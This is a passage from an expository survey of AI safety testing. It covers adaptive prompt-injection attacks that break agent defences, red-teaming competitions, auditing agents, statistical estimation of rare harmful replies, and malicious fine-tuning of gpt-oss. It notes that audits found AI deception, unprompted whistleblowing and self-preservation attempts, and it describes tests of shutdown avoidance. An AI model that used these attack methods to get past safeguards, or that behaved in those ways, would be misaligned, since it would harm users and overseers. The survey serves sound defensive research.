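| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

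The problem with fixed attacks is clearest in the GPT-5 Mini columns. The standard attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Under the adaptive search, some defences seemed to help, notably Spotlighting and PIGuard. However, each figure comes from one search per task on only 80 tasks, and Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table may be noise. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

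They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors faced 40 challenges based on AgentDojo tasks and broke all of them. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but the organisers hid the models' names and did not tell competitors which challenges had a defence.

The competition and the evolutionary search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. At least one person succeeded on each, whereas the search succeeded on 69%. Only three people attempted all 29, and the search did better than two of them. The third succeeded on 75%. Much of the human advantage came from having many people try different ideas, while the search had a single run at each combination.

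### What the choice of defences shows

The study shows that a near-zero attack success rate in the usual kind of test is very weak evidence of security, since defences that worked in quite different ways had such rates and still broke. It doesn't show that every defence fails, and because Nasr and colleagues picked the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, the share that broke isn't an estimate for defences in general. They also warn against using the numbers to rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to another.

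More importantly, the study left out a class of defences, such as CaMeL, that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted content. In most of the chosen tasks, hidden instructions could not change such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. These defences restrict what an agent can do, because many useful tasks require it to decide its next step from what it has just read. Developers who accept that restriction seem to have some strong protection available.

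The attackers also had the advantage of seeing the filters' confidence scores, which a company might keep secret, and the reinforcement-learning adversary read the method section of each defence's paper. Keeping MELON's design secret would have helped a little, but the defence would still have failed most of the time. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% of the time with full details.

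### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more human attackers than a developer could employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow, and the attacker had to cause a specific violation, such as revealing another patient's medical records. AI systems judged the attempts first, and experts from government AI institutes handled appeals.

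Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 violations. Every model failed in every type of scenario it faced. Attacks hidden in content the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports another public challenge, in which participants used hidden instructions to try to make an email assistant take unauthorised actions.

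Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single query caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. The rise is steep partly because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting without these attacks would need more attempts.

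*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is Gray Swan's next large study, done with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 newer models by hiding instructions in content that tool-using, coding and computer-using agents would read. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of this. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a model scored the message.

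Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more secure, which matches the results of the 2025 competition. The success rates are percentages of all attempts, including beginners' failures, so they are much lower than those in Nasr and colleagues' table, which gives the percentage of tasks on which any of up to 800 queries succeeded.

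Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an "upper bound" on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which real attackers seldom do. This made the participants stronger adversaries than most real attackers, but the rates are still not an upper bound on the worst case. They are averages over all attempts, so they are lower than the success rate of the best attack found.

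The study also shows that the source of recorded attacks matters. The researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus. A developer who tested a robust model only with attacks collected from weak ones could get a perfect score without learning much about the model's robustness.

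The competitions have continued because recorded attacks go out of date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends them especially for models that already resist known attacks (*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest on hidden instructions with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A separate contest in late November covered 24 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists attack success rates per attempt from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range is similar to the earlier study's, but the tasks and participants also changed, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether models have become more secure.

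### Automated auditing agents

The searches described so far start with a specific failure and look for an input that causes it. Auditing agents explore more broadly. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to explore, and an auditor model acts it out with the target over many turns, playing the user and making up the results of the target's tool calls. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different continuation, which lets it search within a single scenario.

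A separate model scores the finished transcript against a fixed rubric and summarises what the target did. The behaviours of interest include deception, attempts at self-preservation and cheating on tasks. Marks (2025) reports in *Petri* that the first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. The trial found deception and unprompted whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

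Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January and tried to make them more realistic, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains the tool with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 seeds. Others have adapted the approach. *A Multi-Agent Extension for Petri* lets an auditor test several agents together, and Song and Qi's *ANCHOR* audits agents that work through a command line.

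Findings from these tools are harder to check than those from the competitions. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but usually not whether a reply was deceptive, so the result depends on the scoring model. Nasr and colleagues warn that such models make mistakes and that an adversary can learn to exploit them. A person therefore needs to read the transcripts with the worst scores, and also some with good scores to catch failures the scoring model missed. Running the same scenario again shows whether the behaviour was a one-off.

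The auditor's coverage depends heavily on the seeds. The auditor can take a seed in directions its writer did not foresee, but it is unlikely to reach a kind of situation that no seed suggests. The share of transcripts with bad behaviour isn't a failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the situations to find problems.

### How success grows with more attempts

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

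1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent probability p = 0.5% of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 39% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000. A low failure rate per attempt can therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. When p is too small to observe directly, estimating it requires other methods.

Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success. In Dziemian and colleagues' main rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and people may also have concentrated on those that looked promising. An average rate can overstate the risk in some situations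 and understate it in others.

For each model in that competition, the total number of successes grew roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. The total includes slight variations on the same attack, so this growth doesn't show that many distinct weaknesses remained to be found. One template accounted for 63 of the successful attacks that the researchers replayed, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For some models the line became steeper partway through, probably when someone found a template they could reuse in other attacks.

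The success rate of attacks can depend as much on who is attacking as on how often they attack. All the attacks based on that template came from one person. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and testing agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If the best attackers stay away, the success rate of attacks on a model can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

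Some testers measure the attacker's budget in money instead of attempts or hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar figure makes it easier to judge which attackers are a threat, but a better attack method could lower it at any time.

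When new successes become rare, more of the same search is unlikely to be worthwhile. But the slowdown doesn't show how far the result is from the worst case, because other methods may still find failures that this one can't. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet people found working attacks on all the combinations where it had failed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several independent runs would have done better than one long one.

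A search can also stall and then recover. In a reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel, the adversary's early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into an attack that beat the defence. A tester who had stopped during the early attempts would have reported that Data Sentinel was secure.

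## Estimating failures too rare to see in a test

When a test finds no failures, the system might never fail, or it might fail too rarely for a test of that size to show. The difference matters for a model that answers millions of queries a day. Several methods can estimate probabilities that ordinary testing would need millions of samples to measure. Most use an adversary to make the failure more common, then correct the estimate for that increase.

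### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent samples. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, a tester finds the value of p at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 1,000 samples, the limit is 0.3%, and for large n it is close to 3/n. If the test finds x failures, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of x or fewer failures is 5%. These limits are one-sided. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and gives an upper limit of 0.37% for 1,000 samples with no failures.

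A test of 1,000 samples with no failures is weak evidence about large-scale use, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. Even a true rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million queries. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million takes about three million samples without a failure.

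The bound applies only to the distribution the samples came from. A tester can sample new queries to a language model, or new replies to the same query, since the model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. A model's failure rate in ordinary use is the average elicitation probability over the queries people send. If an adversary may send any one query from a permitted set, the worst-case failure rate is the highest elicitation probability in that set.

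### Ten thousand replies to the same query

Many tests sample only one reply per query, so they can't distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from one of 1%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once with "greedy" decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

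| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on greedy replies but not after repeated sampling. A persistent user might need many attempts to get a harmful reply, since for some requests the first one came only after thousands of harmless replies.

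A small model judged which replies were harmful, and even rare mistakes by this judge could greatly inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful reply even from a safe model. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such mistakes don't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge could make mistakes.

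### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of compute, and nearly all the replies are harmless. Importance sampling instead draws replies from a second model, the proposal, which acts as an adversary by misbehaving more often. The tester measures how much more likely the proposal was to produce each harmful reply, then weights the reply to correct for the difference.

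Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives reply x to the query, and q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After drawing k replies x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub> from the proposal, the estimate of the elicitation probability is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

A tester who has the models can easily calculate both probabilities, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

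For example, suppose a model has only two possible harmful replies to a query. It gives reply A with probability 0.00009 and reply B with probability 0.00001, so the elicitation probability is 0.0001. The proposal gives A 10% of the time and B 20% of the time. Each A therefore gets a weight of 0.00009/0.1 = 0.0009, and each B gets 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. Among 500 replies from the proposal, a tester can expect 50 As and 100 Bs. With those counts, the estimate is (50 × 0.0009 + 100 × 0.00005)/500 = 0.0001, which matches the elicitation probability.

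With 500 replies from the model itself, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harm. In this example, ordinary sampling would need about 700,000 replies to match the precision of 500 weighted ones.

The method works much less well if the proposal rarely produces an important kind of failure. Suppose the model also has a harmful reply C, which it gives with probability 0.0009 but which the proposal gives only once in a million replies. The true elicitation probability is now 0.001, but a tester who draws 500 replies will almost always miss C and still report about 0.0001. The estimator remains unbiased only because about one run in 2,000 will include C, with a weight of 900, and give an estimate of about 1.8, which is impossible for a probability. A typical run therefore underestimates the probability, much as a search underestimates the worst case.

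Angell and colleagues used a form of activation steering to make each model unsafe without retraining it. They averaged the model's internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, took the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with refusing, and weakened that direction while the model wrote. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but also more replies that the original model would hardly ever give, which makes the estimate noisier.

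They therefore kept the proposal close to the original model. One option was to blend the token probabilities of the original and the unsafe version at each step, which guarantees that the proposal can produce any reply the original can. They could also let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens before the original took over. An automatic procedure used 10% of the queries to choose the settings expected to give the least noisy estimates.

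The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. This reduction is much smaller than in the example above because a real proposal matches the model's own harmful replies much less closely. Still, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in two of the models, although on only 20 leading questions for each behaviour.

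These checks cover only some of the estimates. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples and left out queries for which those samples contained no harm. Some of their estimates, down to about five in a trillion, are far too small to confirm by ordinary sampling. The method also needs the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn queries to models that don't reason before answering.

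### Small changes to the query

A low elicitation probability for one query is weak evidence that similar queries also have low probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each request, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

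Ordinary sampling confirmed the overall pattern. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. The estimate for one wording therefore greatly understates the chance of success for an adversary who can choose the wording. A user who happens to phrase the same request differently may also get a harmful answer.

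### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Since elicitation probabilities vary so much, a developer may want to know how high they will get among the next million queries. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a test with far fewer queries. They measure each test query's elicitation probability and extrapolate from the highest ones, even when none is high enough to cause a visible failure.

The quantity to forecast is Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. To estimate it, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p to a score:

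ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out small probabilities. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1%, and 0.37 for 50%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, describes the largest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the largest score exceeds ψ is

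1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is approximately ε for small ε. The chance of exceeding ψ is therefore roughly e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in ψ.

Individual scores have the same kind of tail, because the largest of m scores exceeds a high level about m times as often as a single score does. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

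ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. By definition, the score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n. Substituting this gives −ln n = aψ + b, so

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting the score back gives the forecast Q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ)). Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Every tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the highest elicitation probability is forecast to be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. A single reply to any one of the 1,000 test queries would be unlikely to show a failure.

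The choice of the Gumbel shape rests partly on an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Jones and colleagues suggest that sampling more queries resembles optimising for longer. The formula sets no ceiling below 100% on elicitation probabilities, so it implies that enough queries will eventually include one that almost always elicits the behaviour. If a model's probabilities have a lower ceiling, long-range forecasts will be too high.

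### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, the versions from before safety training. To save computation, most tests measured the target's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the model to calculate.

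The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The overall average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both overall figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

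Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it. The method therefore tends to forecast too high. In a separate experiment, the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

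Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence when each gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when every pᵢ is small. Forecasts from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

In a more realistic but smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The forecasts also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, with 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in place of the hostile queries.

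### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the forecast

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer can try to meet this assumption by testing on past users' queries or running a small beta test. But Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, a shift the paper did not test.

An adaptive attacker modifies queries that nearly work instead of drawing more of the same kind, so it can reach queries that the original distribution would almost never produce. For example, AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, and a forecast based on variations of it would have given no information about what Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search could find. Such forecasts are still useful for estimating how often a fixed population of users will encounter failures.

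Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast directly from their estimates. If a share G of test queries has an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Gⁿ. They fitted this to 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70% accurately. But they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts. Forecasting for unfamiliar requests should be harder.

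Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for failures also has weaknesses. It can find a failure so contrived that no user would ever run into it, or miss a common one by searching the wrong kinds of input. They suggest combining the two approaches and updating the forecast during deployment, when fresh queries could show whether the distribution has changed.

### A lower bound from a partly explored tree

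Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts can both overestimate the elicitation probability. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on it, given a fixed definition of harm. Like BEAVER, their method searches the tree of possible replies to a query.

Nazeri and colleagues assume that once a partial reply is harmful, nothing the model adds can make it harmless. When the search reaches a harmful branch, it can therefore count the branch's whole probability and stop exploring it. Suppose it finds one harmful opening with probability 0.00002 and another, on a separate branch, with probability 0.000003. No reply can begin both ways, so the elicitation probability is at least their sum, 0.000023. It could be higher, because the unexplored part of the tree may contain more harmful replies.

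The bound is valid no matter how the search finds the branches. Nazeri and colleagues guide their search with a steering direction similar to the one Angell and colleagues use, and explore branches that are both fairly likely and close to that direction. If the direction is wrong, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker but still correct. An importance-sampling estimate, by contrast, can exceed the true value if the sample happens to include too many heavily weighted replies.

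The table compares this bound with the two-sided binomial interval for the same budget of 1,000 tokens. In the first row, that budget was only enough for about a dozen complete replies. All four rows use the same randomness settings.

| Model and topic of the request | Binomial interval | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 to 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 0 to 5% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
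| Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | 0 to 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, robbery | 0 to 12% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower limit was zero every time. The tree search proved that each model would sometimes fail, and it produced examples that a developer could use in training. In one case, it found an unlikely opening token after which the model gave a harmful answer.

The bounds vary widely in practical importance. If a million users sent the second request, the bound guarantees at least a one-in-three chance of at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the bound guarantees only a 0.003% chance even over a billion repetitions. The true probabilities could be much higher, since this method gives no upper bound. In the first three tests, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one would count as a failure.

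### Estimating a failure without finding one

The methods described so far all require the tester to find or sample an example of the failure, or at least to measure the probability of a specified example. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a tester could do without examples. They tried to estimate how often a model that always picks its most likely token would output a given token on inputs drawn from a formally defined distribution.

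Wu and Hilton used small models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each combination of model and distribution. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 inputs, so ordinary sampling would almost always find no instances of the target token.

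Two of the four methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely. One of these adapted a standard gradient-based jailbreak search. Wu and Hilton point out that almost any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate the importance weights.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, did not search for inputs. The better one recorded the model's internal activations just before it chose a token. It split each activation into two parts, one along a direction that makes the target token more likely and the other containing the remainder, and assumed that the two parts vary independently. Pairing each first part with every remainder turns n samples into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token even though no real sample did.

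Importance sampling was more accurate, but it must fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but one can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random. If a similarly reliable method existed for harmful behaviour, it could detect failures that no search can find. So far, the experiments show only that this approach beats ordinary sampling on single tokens in small models.

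*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents another method that works on activations. It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability of passing them all is one in a million. At each step, the method discards activations below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The variations follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor.

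Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which makes the score infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer estimating a real risk wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu replace the score with one that stays finite and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

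How heavily a score penalises underestimates can change which method looks best. Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate q of a true probability p is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Wu and Hilton's activation method tends to overestimate, so it could beat multilevel splitting under a score like this. When both kinds of error were penalised about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

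### Training an agent to find rare behaviour

The nonprofit lab Transluce trains models called investigator agents to write prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that favours prompts resembling natural text. Training these agents with reinforcement learning is difficult when the behaviour is rare, because nearly every attempt fails and earns the same reward.

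Transluce's solution is the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a stated description, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. As with importance sampling, the replies come from a proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward for a prompt x and a sampled reply y:

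λS(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x)

S is a score for how clearly the reply shows the behaviour, and λ is the weight on that score. The probabilities under the tested model and the proposal are p and q, as before. The investigator can earn a higher reward by finding prompts that make the bad reply more likely, even if the tested model never gives it.

Importance sampling averages the ratio p/q, while this reward averages its logarithm. The result is a lower bound because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers can never exceed the logarithm of the numbers' average. In the earlier example with replies A and B, suppose the proposal gives only harmful replies, A a third of the time and B two thirds, and both have a score of zero. The average reward is then −10.1, and e^(−10.1) is about 0.00004, below the true elicitation probability of 0.0001. If the proposal gave A 90% of the time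 and B 10%, matching their proportions among the model's own harmful replies, the bound would be exactly 0.0001. Unlike Nazeri and colleagues' sum, the average is estimated from sampled replies, so a measured value can exceed the true probability by chance.

### How often the triggering queries occur

A prompt that nearly always causes a failure may matter little in ordinary use if nobody would send it. In the FAR.AI talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) explained that Transluce's investigators learn which situations bring out a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in real use. Developers with access to user data can measure that likelihood directly. For others, Transluce has been working on models that simulate realistic users.

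In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. In one case, a model answered an English question about ethics in Russian. For each pattern, they sampled many replies and estimated how often the behaviour appeared, which ranged from 1% of replies to nearly all of them. These rates are for a given kind of prompt, so they don't show how many users will see the behaviour.

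The search also exploited gaps in the definitions. An early judge for self-harm labelled advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People then reviewed the transcripts and refined the definitions until the judge's labels consistently matched their own.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures that ordinary users are likely to meet. It searches over categories of queries, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, instead of individual prompts. One model proposes categories and another writes realistic queries for each, after training on public collections of real conversations. A third model scores how badly the tested model's replies break a stated principle. A filter steers the search away from queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

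The search found violations of 12 principles, such as not being sexist, across seven models. In one case, requests in Chinese for a list of future technologies were especially likely to get the answer that AI would rule humanity. With the same number of queries, the search found worse categories of requests than random sampling, which represented an ordinary deployment.

A category makes it easier to estimate the failure rate in use. If one query in 10,000 belongs to the category and 10% of the replies to such queries are bad, the overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000, because other categories can only add failures. The calculation depends on how common the category is among a product's users, who may ask quite different questions from the people whose queries are in the public collections.

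## Retraining a model to find the worst it could do

In the attacks described so far, the adversary chose the model's input but didn't change the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) and delete any filters that came with it. The developer can't take the model back once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month.

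Each strategy in the adversary set now includes a way of changing the model, so the worst case covers everything the model could be made to do. Its behaviour at release is weak evidence of that. A model that refuses every dangerous request at release might answer them all after a day of further training.

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the test result again depends on the attacker's budget. A useful test also has to compare that result with what the attacker could do without the model.

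### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible through further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in which OpenAI tracks severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the danger level there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

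The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. In one stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals down to nearly 0% without much loss of ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

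The released model's score can be misleading. The model scored zero on a test of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

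In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On external tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the training barely changed the scores, and gpt-oss never beat o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse didn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which the specialist training didn't fix.

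OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They also argue that the release added little risk, because on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well. If anything, this comparison overstated the relative risk of gpt-oss, since the other models did not get the same malicious training. But the researchers acknowledge that a series of releases could each add only a little risk and still reach a dangerous level together.

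### Whether outsiders could do better

Like any search, malicious fine-tuning gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI probably had better training methods than almost any attacker, so there is good reason to take the result seriously. However, Wallace and colleagues list several ways their search may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did no further pretraining, for example on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

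Outsiders also have much more time. The weights will remain available while training methods improve and newer models make it easier to produce good training data, and a test from August 2025 can't account for these improvements.

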